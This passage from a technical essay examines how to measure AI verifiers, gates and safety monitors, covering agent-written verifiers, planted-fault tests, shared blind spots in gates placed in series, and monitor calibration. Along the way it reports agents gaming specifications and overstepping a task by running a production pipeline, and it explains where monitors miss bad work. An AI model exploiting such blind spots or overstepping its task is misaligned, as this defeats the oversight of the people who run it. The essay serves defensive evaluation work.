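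The ten bad runs and ten good ones form 100 pairs of one bad and one good run. In 82 of these the two runs come from different tasks, and the predictor ranks 81 of them correctly. It ties on the 18 pairs from the same task, which count as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. In general:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × between-task AUROC

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. It is 18% in this example but shrinks as tasks are added. In the coding benchmarks that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, w was below 0.07%, so the pooled figure said almost nothing about runs of the same task. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, derives the same formula for attempts at mathematics problems. If a test includes only one attempt per problem, w is 0, and even a very high AUROC can't show that a predictor distinguishes good attempts from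 bad ones at the same problem.

The first three rows below are from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, the fourth is from Bulut, and the last is from *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026).

| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Task's failure rate, ignoring the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Agent's first 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Agent's first 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
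| Model's internal state after 4 tokens | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| Model's certainty about its answer | 0.799 | 0.583 |

(Bulut's two figures come from different samples of attempts.)

Knowing which tasks are hard still helps a system decide which to attempt. In one simulation with a fixed budget, a policy that used difficulty estimates solved 162 tasks, while working through the tasks in order solved 53. But this knowledge doesn't help a system decide which run of a given task to stop. In another simulation, stopping runs early improved results only when the within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. Early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55.

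Working gates can also have a milder form of this problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that a model judging software patches was more lenient on easy issues. This leniency can raise the pooled J even if the model is no better at separating good patches from bad on any given issue.

### Verifiers written by agents

An average can also combine many separate gates, some of which always give the same answer. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents the instructions and environment for a task. Instead of solving it, the agents had to write a verifier, a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects every invalid one. Agents that build their own training data could use such programs to decide which solutions to keep or reward, so a faulty verifier could do repeated damage.

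The 222 tasks come from six benchmarks and involve calling tools, changing the state of an environment or repairing software. Every task has both valid and invalid solutions, which the agents never saw:

- The 1,566 valid solutions consist of 222 reference solutions, 840 versions with cosmetic changes, and 504 that use a different implementation or sequence of steps.
- The 3,427 invalid solutions consist of 2,629 ordinary errors, such as a missing step or a slightly wrong value, and 798 attacks, most of which try to trick the verifier.

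Yin and colleagues checked that the solutions to each task would expose a verifier that accepted everything, rejected everything or accepted only the reference solution. They also removed 45 of the original 267 tasks because the benchmarks' own verifiers or answer keys were faulty. In 35 of these, the verifier counted skipped tests as passed.

They tested 19 models in a common harness (the program that runs the agent) and 17 other combinations of model and harness, for a total of 36 configurations. The scores below are averages over tasks, and a verifier that crashes or gives no verdict gets no credit.

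| Model and harness | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 75.8% | 90.4% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra, common harness | 67.4% | 94.6% | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, common harness | 67.7% | 86.3% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, common harness | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 32.3% | 93.9% | 0.26 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini, common harness | 21.1% | 89.5% | 0.11 |
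| Always reject | 0% | 100% | 0 |

All 36 configurations were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. High rejection rates alone prove little, as the last row shows. A program that rejects everything would also be right on 68.6% of solutions, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini was right on 67.0%, according to the published counts. Resistance to attacks is equally weak evidence. On the 47 software-repair tasks, the verifiers GPT-5.1 wrote accepted no attacks and no valid solutions.

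Yin and colleagues analysed task-by-task records for nine models. For each model, 87.9% to 96.0% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task. They also reran GPT-6 Astra in four settings, and in each one 68 to 75 of its 222 verifiers rejected every solution.

In one of those settings, the average J was 0.59 and 75 of the 222 verifiers rejected everything. Since these 75 each had a J of 0, the other 147 must have averaged about 0.89 (0.59 × 222/147). About two-thirds of the verifiers were good and one-third were useless, and 0.59 describes neither group. A developer who saw only the average might try to improve all the verifiers a little, when finding and replacing the constant ones should come first.

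### How one wrong check rejects everything

A verifier usually accepts a solution only if it passes every check. One mistaken check can therefore reject every valid solution, while a missing check lets through only the errors it would have caught. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the table's two columns. These constant verifiers, like Uniphore's diversity judge, are probably not cases of base-rate collapse.

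Yin and colleagues read the code of selected verifiers and found that 16 of them, across 12 tasks, rejected valid solutions because they checked for conditions that the task didn't impose. In a shopping task, one agent's keyword list for office items left out "headphones", so its verifier found only two office items in an order that contained three and rejected all nine valid solutions. In a banking task, an agent's list of permitted tools omitted a harmless query that the valid solutions used, so its verifier also rejected all nine.

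The agents had tested their verifiers with their own solutions, but for eight of the 16 verifiers, all of these solutions happened to satisfy the mistaken condition. One verifier rejected any software patch that edited a file named `__init__.py`, although the task allowed such edits. The agent tested it with a patch to a different file, which the verifier accepted. The verifier then rejected all four hidden valid patches because they edited an `__init__.py` file. In another setting, the same model wrote a verifier that protected only the test files. It accepted all four valid patches and rejected all ten invalid ones.

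For the remaining eight verifiers, the agent never saw its program accept a complete solution. Tests with invalid solutions couldn't reveal the problem, because a program that rejects everything passes them all. Some agents had also used up their 20 allowed environment runs. With higher reasoning effort in the common harness, GPT-6 Astra exceeded this limit on 77 of 127 tasks, up from 4, and its average J rose by only 0.005.

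Yin and colleagues chose these 16 verifiers to explain failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each cause is. They recommend setting aside some runs to test the final program, and including valid solutions that differ in ways the task permits. They haven't tested whether this helps, but checking that a verifier accepts at least one complete solution seems an obvious minimum.

The problem also occurs outside their benchmark. *Veritas* (2026), which presents a system for generating verifiers, reports that these verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. It also describes the opposite error. A verifier for a task about locating damage in a plate checked only the solution's interface, so it accepted a placeholder that always gave the centre of the plate.

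### An agreement gate with 79.1% precision

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tests a gate that decides which legal requirements a program may check without a judge. A program can check whether a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but deciding whether a disclosure is "adequate" requires judgement. The gate considered 173 conditions from the EU AI Act. For each condition, the system wrote a program and compared its verdicts on example cases with those of a language model serving as the reference judge. The gate admitted the condition only if the program and the judge always agreed. A bad case here is a condition that requires judgement.

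The gate admitted 43 conditions, of which 34 (79.1%) really were checkable by a program. But for 38 of the 173 conditions, the judge had given the same verdict on every example. A program can match such a judge perfectly by always returning that verdict, without reading the example at all. The published percentages determine the counts:

| Judge's verdicts | Checkable conditions admitted | Conditions requiring judgement admitted | Precision | J |
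|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never varied (38 conditions) | 16 of 32 | 0 of 6 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Varied (135 conditions) | 18 of 84 | 9 of 51 | 66.7% | 0.04 |
| All 173 conditions | 34 of 116 | 9 of 57 | 79.1% | 0.14 |

The headline figure is (16 + 18)/43. Where the judge's verdicts varied, the gate accepted 27 conditions, of which 18 were checkable. Overall, 62.2% of the conditions with varied verdicts were checkable, so choosing 27 at random would have produced about 17 checkable ones. The 95% interval for the gate's precision on these conditions runs from 47.8% to 81.4%, so the gate could be considerably better than random selection or somewhat worse.

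Rhodes concludes that the apparent discrimination came from the mix of conditions. That is a fair reading of the second row, but the mix alone doesn't explain the 100% in the first row. If the gate had picked 16 of those 38 conditions at random, about 13 or 14 would have been checkable, and the chance of all 16 being checkable would have been only about 3%. The gate may therefore have had some skill there, but the evidence is weak because only six of the 38 conditions required judgement and a language model assigned the labels.

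The way the results varied with agreement is better evidence against the gate. When Rhodes grouped the conditions by how often the program and the judge agreed, agreement on new examples rose with the grouping, from 29.6% to 76.7%. The share of checkable conditions showed no such trend. It was 55.6%, 75.0%, 62.8% and 62.3% in the lower groups, and 79.1% among the 43 conditions that the gate admitted. Agreement was therefore mainly evidence that a program could reproduce the judge's verdicts.

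### Comparing a gate with each group's base rate

A developer can avoid these problems by calculating J for each task and reporting the average alongside the number of tasks that received a constant answer. Only tasks with both good and bad cases can be included, because J is undefined without both and rejecting everything is correct when every case in a task is bad.

The pooled score also needs to be compared with a baseline that uses only each group's base rate. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) proves that scoring every case by its group's base rate gives the highest AUROC possible without further information. In the two-task example, this baseline rejects all attempts at the hard task and accepts all attempts at the easy one, for a J of 0.8. A pooled J of 0.8 on these tasks is therefore no evidence that a gate examines the attempts.

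Models used as judges can be only slightly more accurate than a constant answer, or even less accurate. *JudgeSense* (2026) compares the accuracy of 25 judges with that of always giving the most common answer on each task. When the task was to rate the coherence of a text from 1 to 5, the best judge was only ten percentage points more accurate than always answering "4". In an experiment by Rhodes, more detailed instructions led four models to agree on 71 conditions they had previously disagreed on. The label they agreed on was right 57.7% of the time, while calling every condition checkable would have been right 74.6% of the time.

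The baseline for a case must not use that case's own outcome, so evaluators often calculate its base rate from the other cases in its group. Bulut points out that this reverses the ranking within a group. In the hard task, eight of the other nine attempts are bad when the baseline is calculated for a bad attempt, and all nine are bad when it is calculated for the good one. The good attempt therefore gets a higher predicted chance of being bad, and the within-task AUROC is 0. The correct standard for no discrimination within a group is still 0.5.

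### Groups with few cases

Many groups contain only one label, especially when bad cases are rare. If 2% of cases are bad, a group of ten will include both labels only 18% of the time, and it takes 149 cases to have a 95% chance of getting both. Even in the three main collections used by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, where agents failed in at least half of runs, only 22% to 28% of the model-task combinations included both a success and a failure. Excluding the combinations with only one outcome leaves out many of the easiest and hardest tasks, so the within-task score may not apply to them.

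With few cases, a good gate can look constant by chance. If a gate catches 80% of bad cases and blocks 10% of good ones, it will accept all five cases in a task with one bad case and four good ones about 13% of the time (0.2 × 0.9⁴). A developer should therefore compare the number of tasks with constant answers to the number expected by chance at those error rates.

Near-duplicate cases cause a similar problem. The four valid patches in the `__init__.py` example were one repair and minor variations on it, so the verifier had rejected only one distinct solution. It had also accepted a different patch during the agent's own test. As Yin and colleagues acknowledge, a verifier that rejects every solution in the benchmark might still accept others.

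An average over many tasks can be fairly precise even if the figure for each task is not. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55 for a probe of the agent's internal states, with at most ten runs of each of 142 tasks. They calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, as Wang and Qi did for their judge. Identifying which gates are constant takes more cases from each task, including valid solutions that differ in substance.

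## Gates tested with planted faults, and gates in series

A tester who needs more bad cases for each gate can make them by adding a fault to work they know is good. They send the faulty work to the gate to measure its false-accept rate, and good versions, such as the same work with harmless changes, to measure its false-block rate.

Anthropic ran a test of this kind with planted commands, but without the good versions. Planting is most useful when real bad cases are rare, because a tester can make in an afternoon as many bad cases as might turn up in thousands of real actions. As with matched pairs, though, the share of rejections that are correct in the test will not hold for real traffic.

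*Bounded Loops* applies the method to a catalogue of 69 small agent tasks, such as reconciling a ledger or completing a privacy policy. An agent works on each task until a gate accepts the result or the attempts run out. Most of the gates are short programs written for a single task, and none uses a language model.

### Faults made without looking at the gate

People who test a gate they wrote tend to plant faults they already had in mind when writing it. *Bounded Loops* uses two kinds of fault generator to avoid this. The first is a program that replaces finished work with an empty file, blank space or filler text. An automatic test fails if the program's code imports a gate, reads a gate's source, treats a named task differently or starts another program. The second is an AI agent that is shown the task's purpose and the finished work but not the gate. Five of these agents wrote edits that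 satisfied the task's literal wording but defeated its purpose, for example by keeping a contract's required heading and negating the obligation beneath it.

The type of edit determines the label before any gate sees the result. If testers instead discarded every fault the gate accepted, on the assumption that it must be harmless, they would always measure a false-accept rate of zero.

The work exposed 47 defects in gates that had passed review. One gate checked that a ledger's debits equalled its credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting every transaction. Other gates reported that they could not judge an empty file when they should have rejected it. At one stage, 84 of 233 altered files got this verdict. The false-accept rate left out these hard cases, so it looked perfect.

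### No false acceptances in 209 faults, then 14 in 60

After the repairs, the gates accepted none of the 209 bad versions and rejected none of the 62 good ones. But the researchers had used the same faults to decide what to repair. If developers keep repairing gates until a test set reveals no more errors, they will end with a score of zero on that set even if the gates still miss other faults. The set was also less varied than its size suggests, since 171 of the 209 faults came from three ways of destroying a whole file.

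The researchers then froze the gates and planted a new kind of fault, which kept the structure of the work but removed its content. They produced data files with every required field present but empty, documents with headings and no text, and programs whose functions did nothing. They recorded the results before repairing anything.

| | Faults used for repairs | New kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Bad versions accepted | 0 of 209 | 14 of 60 (23.3%) |
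| 95% interval | 0% to 1.8% | 14.4% to 35.4% |
| Good versions rejected | 0 of 62 | 0 of 35 |
| J | 1 | 0.77 |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, where p is the observed share, n is the number of bad versions and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 14 of 60, the interval is (0.265 ± 0.112)/1.064, or 14.4% to 35.4%. The two intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The 1.8% limit was valid only for faults like those in the old set.

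Ten of the 14 false acceptances had the same cause as the empty ledger. For example, a list with no datasets satisfies the rule that every dataset must have an approved licence. Three others occurred because the researchers had fixed a gate for operating manuals that accepted headings with nothing beneath them, but had not fixed three gates for legal documents with the same weakness. The old faults couldn't reveal this weakness because emptying a file also removes its headings.

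The new faults covered at most 54 tasks, so most gates faced only one or two of them. The 23.3% therefore mainly reflects how many gates have this weakness, not how often each gate lets such faults through.

The count also depends on the labels. The gates at first appeared to accept 21 of 67 bad versions, but a review found that seven of the 21 were good. One task forbade hard-coded pauses in tests, and emptying the tests had also removed the pauses. The review that *Bounded Loops* describes covered only the accepted versions. If some of the 46 rejected versions were also good, the table includes false blocks among the catches, and excluding them would raise the 23.3%.

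Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, found a similar drop in a set of checks for chat software. Their 11 checks passed a correct version of the software and failed a version containing all the known faults, which is the usual evidence that such checks work. But a version whose only fault was that it no longer recognised repeated events also passed all 11. They then added a twelfth check and froze the set, which caught five of ten new faults specified by a critical reader who had not seen the test inputs.

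They then traced the five misses. In three cases, no test input made the faulty code behave differently from the correct code, so a stricter check on the same inputs would not have helped. In the other two, the fault corrupted internal data that the checks couldn't inspect. After five new inputs were added, the existing rules caught all ten faults. Xu and Tao rightly call this a repair result and don't present it as a second measurement. The same caution applies to the result after the fix in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), where the gates first accepted all seven planted tests that checked nothing, then accepted none of them.

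A developer who wants a new measurement after a repair needs a different kind of fault, because more faults of the old kind will mostly confirm that the repair worked.

### Planted faults and real mistakes

Planted faults may be too obvious to test a gate well. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) replaced an early set of obvious faults with subtler ones, such as the correct output for a different scenario. The verifier disagreed with the labels in 9 of 1,200 cases. Two of the faults the verifier accepted changed a circuit's output by a single unit, which was within the stated tolerance, so those two labels may have been too strict.

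Other planted faults do no harm. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports a large test on computer tasks that span several applications. In 5,929 cases, the fault triggered no verifier and the outcome still matched the known correct answer. Counting all of these as misses would understate how well the verifiers perform. The verifiers caught 5,534 faults, if the published categories don't overlap. Only a comparison with the correct answer exposed another 6,394. These are more worrying, because a deployed system would have no answer key to catch them.

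A gate's catch rate also depends on which model makes the mistakes. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had GPT-4o-mini check several models' answers to school mathematics problems. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. The larger model made fewer mistakes, but they were more convincing. A gate tested on planted faults, or on the errors of last year's agent, may therefore catch a much smaller share of a better agent's errors.

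On harder problems, GPT-4.1, the stronger verifier, accepted about 5% of a model's wrong answers, compared with 42% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, and Rajput and colleagues describe this as over-rejection that loses the savings from using a cheap model. But the figures imply that it blocked about 15% of correct answers, with a J of 0.80, so most of the extra cost came from the high rate of wrong answers.

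### Gates that decay without complaints

A gate can also get worse while its code stays the same. *Bounded Loops* distinguishes two ways this happens. A gate becomes "stale" when it starts rejecting legitimate work, for example because its reference data is out of date. The people whose work it blocks complain, so somebody fixes it. A gate becomes "hollow" if the format of the work changes so that the check still runs but no longer constrains anything. It then accepts bad work, and nobody complains because every task appears to succeed.

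Statistics calculated from the gate's own verdicts can hide this failure too. Rajput and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a verifier to decide which of a small model's answers to replace with a stronger model's, then retrained the small model on the replacements, which made it worse. The true error rate of the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32%, but the verifier's estimate stayed near 3%. This was a single training run, and the error rates could follow a different path in another, but the gap is too large to be a quirk. The estimate missed the errors the verifier had accepted, and only an independent check of the answers revealed them.

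*Bounded Loops* proposes detecting hollowing by running a fixed set of planted faults against each gate at successive versions of the software and tracking the false-accept rate. If the rate rises while the gate's code is unchanged, something around the gate has changed.

The researchers have not run this study over time, and their expectation that hollowing is the more common kind of decay is untested. They have added the existing faults to the software's automatic tests, so a change that brings back one of the 47 known defects will fail. This protects the repairs, but a fixed set of faults can't reveal weaknesses to kinds of fault it doesn't contain.

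### Adding gates in series

Developers often respond to an unreliable gate by adding another in series, so that an action takes effect only if every gate accepts it. *Bounded Loops* proves that adding a gate can never raise the false-accept rate or lower the false-block rate, because everything the series accepts also passed the original gate. How much the extra gate helps depends on whether the gates make the same mistakes.

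If their errors are independent, each acceptance adds a fixed amount to the log-odds that the work is good:

ln(true-accept rate / false-accept rate)

The true-accept rate is the share of good cases that the gate accepts, which equals one minus the false-block rate. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) credits this rule to Aksu's "Odds Law", published the same year.

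Gate B from the 1,000-action example accepts 90% of harmless actions and 20% of harmful ones, so its acceptance adds ln(0.9/0.2), or about 1.50, to the log odds that an action is harmless. This raises the odds from 49:1 to about 220:1. A second gate with the same error rates and independent errors would raise them to about 992:1, reducing the chance of harm from 0.45% to 0.10%. A gate that accepts everything adds ln(1/1) = 0, and so does one that rejects at random, however often it rejects. If two of three gates are like this, three approvals in a log provide only as much evidence as one.

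Extra gates also block more harmless actions. Two independent copies of Gate B would block 19% of them, and three would block 27%. J rises from 0.70 to 0.77 with the second copy, then falls to 0.72 with the third.

Resubmission makes bad work more likely to get through a series of gates. The work must still pass every gate, but only one attempt has to succeed. If a gate has a 5% chance of accepting bad work on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that it accepts at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Most tasks in the *Bounded Loops* catalogue allow ten attempts, but their gates always give identical work the same verdict, so the risk there comes from agents that change the work without fixing it.

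### A shared blind spot

Suppose 100 good items and 100 bad ones are sent through a series of gates. Every gate accepts all the good items. Half of the bad items are in a shared blind spot, so every gate accepts them too, and each gate independently accepts 10% of the other 50. The reliability of the series is the share of accepted items that are good. The last column shows what the reliability would be if each gate independently accepted 55% of all bad items.

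| Gates | Bad items accepted by all gates (on average) | Reliability | Reliability with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| 2 | 50.5 | 66.4% | 76.8% |
| 3 | 50.05 | 66.6% | 85.7% |
| 10 | 50 | 66.7% | 99.7% |

Reliability can't exceed 100/150, or 67%, however many gates the developer adds. A gate that is informative when tested alone can be almost useless later in a series. Every gate here has a J of 0.45 when tested alone, but the second gate receives 55 bad items and rejects only 4.5 of them, so its J on the items it receives is 0.08. The third gate's J is below 0.01.

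Han derives the general rule by letting the chance of a false acceptance, a, vary from one bad item to another. For a given item, the gates are assumed to decide independently with the same a, so the chance that k gates all accept it is aᵏ. If every good item passes, the log-odds that an accepted item is good are

log-odds after k gates = initial log-odds − ln(average of aᵏ over bad items)

When a is the same for every bad item, this is the independent rule. When a varies, the average of a² is the square of a's average plus a's variance, so two gates let through more bad items than the independent rule predicts. The first gate removes mainly the items that are easy to catch, so the second gets mostly the hard ones. If a share s of bad items always passes, the average of aᵏ never falls below s, and the gates together can add at most −ln s to the log-odds. In the example, this limit is ln 2,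 or 0.69.

Gates in series can be much less reliable than they would be with independent errors, even without a complete blind spot. In one of Han's examples, half the items are bad, a gate accepts 30% of the bad items on average, and the correlation between two gates' verdicts on the same bad item is 0.3. Of the items that pass all five gates, 4.7% are bad, compared with 0.24% if errors were independent.

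Extra gates can even reduce reliability if they also differ in which good items they are likely to accept. In another example, reliability rises from 69.0% with one gate to 78.7% with five, then falls to 62.3% with 20. The formula implies that only about 18% of good items would pass five gates, and about 1% would pass 20, so even the five-gate setup, the most reliable in this example, would be unusable for most purposes.

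All of Han's evidence comes from simulated data, and measurements on real gates were still in progress. The model also treats the gates as interchangeable, which suits repeated calls to one verifier better than a mix of a program, a model and a person. To measure real gates, Han proposes collecting several verdicts on each of an agent's own mistakes. In simulation, two verdicts per mistake were enough to estimate the correlation roughly (0.27 when the true value was 0.30). Blind spots are harder to measure. Even with five verdicts per mistake, it was nearly impossible to tell whether 10% of mistakes always passed or those mistakes passed 97% of the time, although only the first would cap reliability, at 91%.

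Real gates can share blind spots too, as the 14 judges in Jain and colleagues' tests did. Han recommends replacing similar gates with ones that use a different model family or different evidence. Rajput and colleagues simulated a version of this idea with verifiers whose blind spots were independent. Using four verifiers instead of one reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 76% to 40%. The simulation doesn't show whether real models from different companies have blind spots that independent.

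To test whether two gates in series miss the same faults, *Bounded Loops* proposes planting faults that one gate is known to miss, counting how many the next gate catches, and comparing the share that both accept with the product of their separate false-accept rates. Two gates that each accept 20% of faults would together let through 4% if their errors were independent, and 20% if they missed exactly the same faults. The researchers have not yet run this experiment.

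## Monitor scores, calibration and the choice of threshold

Two gates with different error rates may differ only in strictness. A developer who confuses strictness with discrimination (the ability to tell good actions from bad ones) may replace a gate that only needed a new threshold, or keep adjusting the threshold of a gate that needed replacing.

### Strictness and discrimination in 22 monitors

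Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, but one misbehaves and the other is benign, so a monitor that looked only at the request would have a J of 0. The misbehaviour is of three kinds: breaking safety rules or permissions, giving in to a misleading hint, and "specification gaming" (exploiting a loophole in the task or its grading). The monitors answered true or false.

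False-accept rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Monitors that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two error rates. Yang and colleagues see this as an inherent tension between safety and usefulness, but the figure suggests that the monitors differed in both strictness and discrimination. Differences in strictness alone would have placed the results along a single falling curve, probably with a much stronger negative correlation. If only discrimination had varied, the better monitors would have made fewer errors of both kinds, and the correlation would have been positive.

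The individual results fit this reading. Many monitors had both more misses and more false alarms than some other monitor, which a difference in strictness can't explain. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast were among the few that no other model beat on both. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed less than most models but raised moderately more false alarms, as they would if they were merely stricter.

Changing the prompt seems to have mainly changed how strict the monitors were, much as the airline policy had made GPT-5.6 Sol stricter. When the prompt asked for quoted evidence, the monitors missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms on the benign versions. Some of those alarms may have been correct, because the safety questions came from a collection in which people chose the better of two answers, and the better answer to a harmful request can still be harmful.

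Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on a collection of 153,581 examples and on separate parts of it. Training on safety violations in code cut its false-accept rate for such violations from 59% to 0%, with a false-block rate of 3%. J rose from at most 0.41 to 0.97, so the model became much better at telling violations from acceptable actions. But after this training it missed 86% of specification gaming in code, so J there was at most 0.14.

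After training on responses that gave in to hints, the model flagged 64% to 93% of benign responses, so its J was at most 0.36, and at most 0.07 in the worst category. It had moved most of the way towards rejecting everything. Counting only misses would make this training look better, because they were low in almost every category. Training on the full collection reduced false alarms overall, but the model missed 70% of specification gaming, compared with 49% before training. The test recorded only verdicts, so we can't tell whether a different threshold would have avoided some of those extra misses.

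### "Conservative" judges

*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a recording of an agent's work into a reusable program. Two judges decide whether the program works or needs another revision. The researchers later compared the judges' decisions with the benchmark's own checks, counting a program as reliable if it succeeded in all three test runs. J is calculated from the published rates.

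| Benchmark | Agent model | Unreliable programs rejected | Reliable programs rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceBoard | GPT-5.6 Terra | 94.4% | 88.6% | 0.06 |
| ScienceBoard | Claude Opus 5 | 92.7% | 77.8% | 0.15 |
| OSWorld | GPT-5.6 Terra | 87.6% | 59.9% | 0.28 |
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 5 | 69.3% | 64.7% | 0.05 |

Suh and colleagues call the judges conservative and say this raises costs without hurting reliability. The judges are strict, partly because an abstention counts as a failure, but they are also poor at telling reliable programs from unreliable ones. Their d′ ranges from 0.13 to 0.90, compared with about 1.2 for Sol on the airline and retail episodes. A more lenient threshold would therefore accept more good programs, but also many more bad ones.

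### Good rankings with the wrong numbers

A monitor's scores are more informative than its verdicts because they also show how it ranks the cases on each side of its threshold. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models rate coding sessions from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm). An AI editor produced the 2,904 test cases by inserting failures, such as exposed credentials or unauthorised deletions, into real sessions. Several other models, which were given the details of each inserted failure, produced the reference ratings and reviewed them in several stages.

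The study uses Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of a model's ratings with the order of the reference ratings, and mean absolute error, which is the average gap in points between each rating and its reference rating. Suppose the reference ratings are spread evenly from 3 to 10. A monitor that always rates two points too low and a monitor that rates everything 6 both have a mean absolute error of 2. But the first monitor has a perfect rank correlation, and adding two points to each rating would correct it, while the second doesn't rank the cases at all.

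Claude Opus 4.8 had the best rank correlation, at 0.90, although Claude models tended to give low ratings. Two of the published examples show why this tendency matters when choosing a threshold. In one, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, changing data in ways that were hard to reverse. In the other, an agent saved a website token that was public by design.

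| Model | Production run (reference 8) | Public token (reference 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |

If ratings of 7 or more triggered a review, Opus would flag neither session and GPT-5.5 would flag both. With a threshold of 4, Opus would classify both correctly, but no threshold could separate the sessions for GPT-5.5 or Sonnet 4.6, which rated them equally. These two cases were chosen to illustrate disagreement. Over the whole test, GPT-5.5 had the lowest mean absolute error of any single model, at 0.90 points.

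Apollo Research tried three ways of improving the ratings. Letting models reason first raised the rank correlation of small models by 0.06 to 0.09 but made little difference to the strongest ones. Averaging repeated ratings from one model barely reduced the error of most models, because it removes random variation but leaves the model's bias. Averaging ratings from different models worked better: GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 together had a rank correlation of 0.91 and an error of 0.85, and the best trio for each measure reached a correlation of 0.92 and an error of 0.82. These figures are upper bounds, because Apollo chose the combinations on the same data it used to measure them.

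None of these methods fits a model's scale to labelled cases, which would directly correct a consistent bias. A table that replaced each rating with the average reference rating for similar cases would correct the numbers. It would also preserve the ranking, as long as the replacements rose with the original ratings.

Combining models from one company adds less than combining models from different companies. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 had a rank correlation of 0.93 with each other, higher than any model's correlation with the reference, so they probably share some of their errors, as gates in series can. A single threshold may also work unevenly across types of failure, since one model's average error could differ by up to 0.9 points between types.

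The reference ratings are uncertain. Other language models produced them, so a model could do well by sharing those models' biases. The researchers also revised the rating process until its results matched their own judgement in 99 of 100 cases, so that figure isn't an independent test.

### Getting a score from a yes-or-no answer

A language model that answers only "yes" or "no" still has a score, because it calculates a probability for each possible next token before choosing one. Suh and colleagues use these probabilities in a gate that checks each click, keystroke or command before their programs carry it out. The model answers "yes" if the step should run now and "no" if it shouldn't, and the gate calculates

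block score = P(no) / (P(no) + P(yes))

where each probability includes variants such as "No" and "NO". The gate blocks the step if the score reaches the threshold.

Taking the model's more likely answer is roughly the same as using a threshold of 0.5, so a model with Gate D's scores would always output "yes".

Gulati and Wunder measured how much information verdicts can omit. They had three fairly small models solve school mathematics problems from GSM8K and harder ones from MATH, then judge their own answers. They compared these verdicts with the token probabilities behind them. The AUROC of a yes-or-no verdict equals its balanced accuracy, so J can be calculated from the AUROC.

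| Model | Problems | Wrong answers | J of verdicts | AUROC of verdicts | AUROC of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 6.1% | 0.41 | 0.703 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 8.1% | 0.16 | 0.582 | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 17.8% | 0.09 | 0.545 | 0.697 |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 18.4% | 0.20 | 0.602 | 0.822 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 27.0% | 0.23 | 0.614 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 49.4% | 0.04 | 0.522 | 0.696 |

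Judging by its verdicts on MATH, Llama is almost uninformative, but its scores rank a right answer above a wrong one about 70% of the time. Qwen's scores on GSM8K have the highest AUROC in the table, even though its verdicts have a J of only 0.16. If the two bell curves of signal detection theory apply, these figures fit a judge that rejects about 17% of wrong answers and 0.5% of right ones. Moving the threshold could then raise J to about 0.58. (The figures would equally fit the mirror image, a judge that rejects nearly everything.)

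### Scores crowded near 0 and 1

The scores that Gulati and Wunder examined were heavily saturated, meaning that most were close to 0 or 1. Depending on the model and the problems, 68% to 96% were either at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. Many scores were also identical; Gemma's 1,319 scores on GSM8K, for example, took only 144 different values. The scores still carried much more information than accept-or-reject verdicts, and ties hardly affected a small review. When the researchers selected the 5% of answers that looked most doubtful, no more than two answers ever shared the score at the cutoff.

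Much of the ranking depends on small differences between scores near the ends of the scale. A developer who rounds scores to two decimals, or tries thresholds only in steps of 0.01, could lose most of the ranking. Converting the scores to log-odds spreads them out. For example, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.9999 becomes 9.2.

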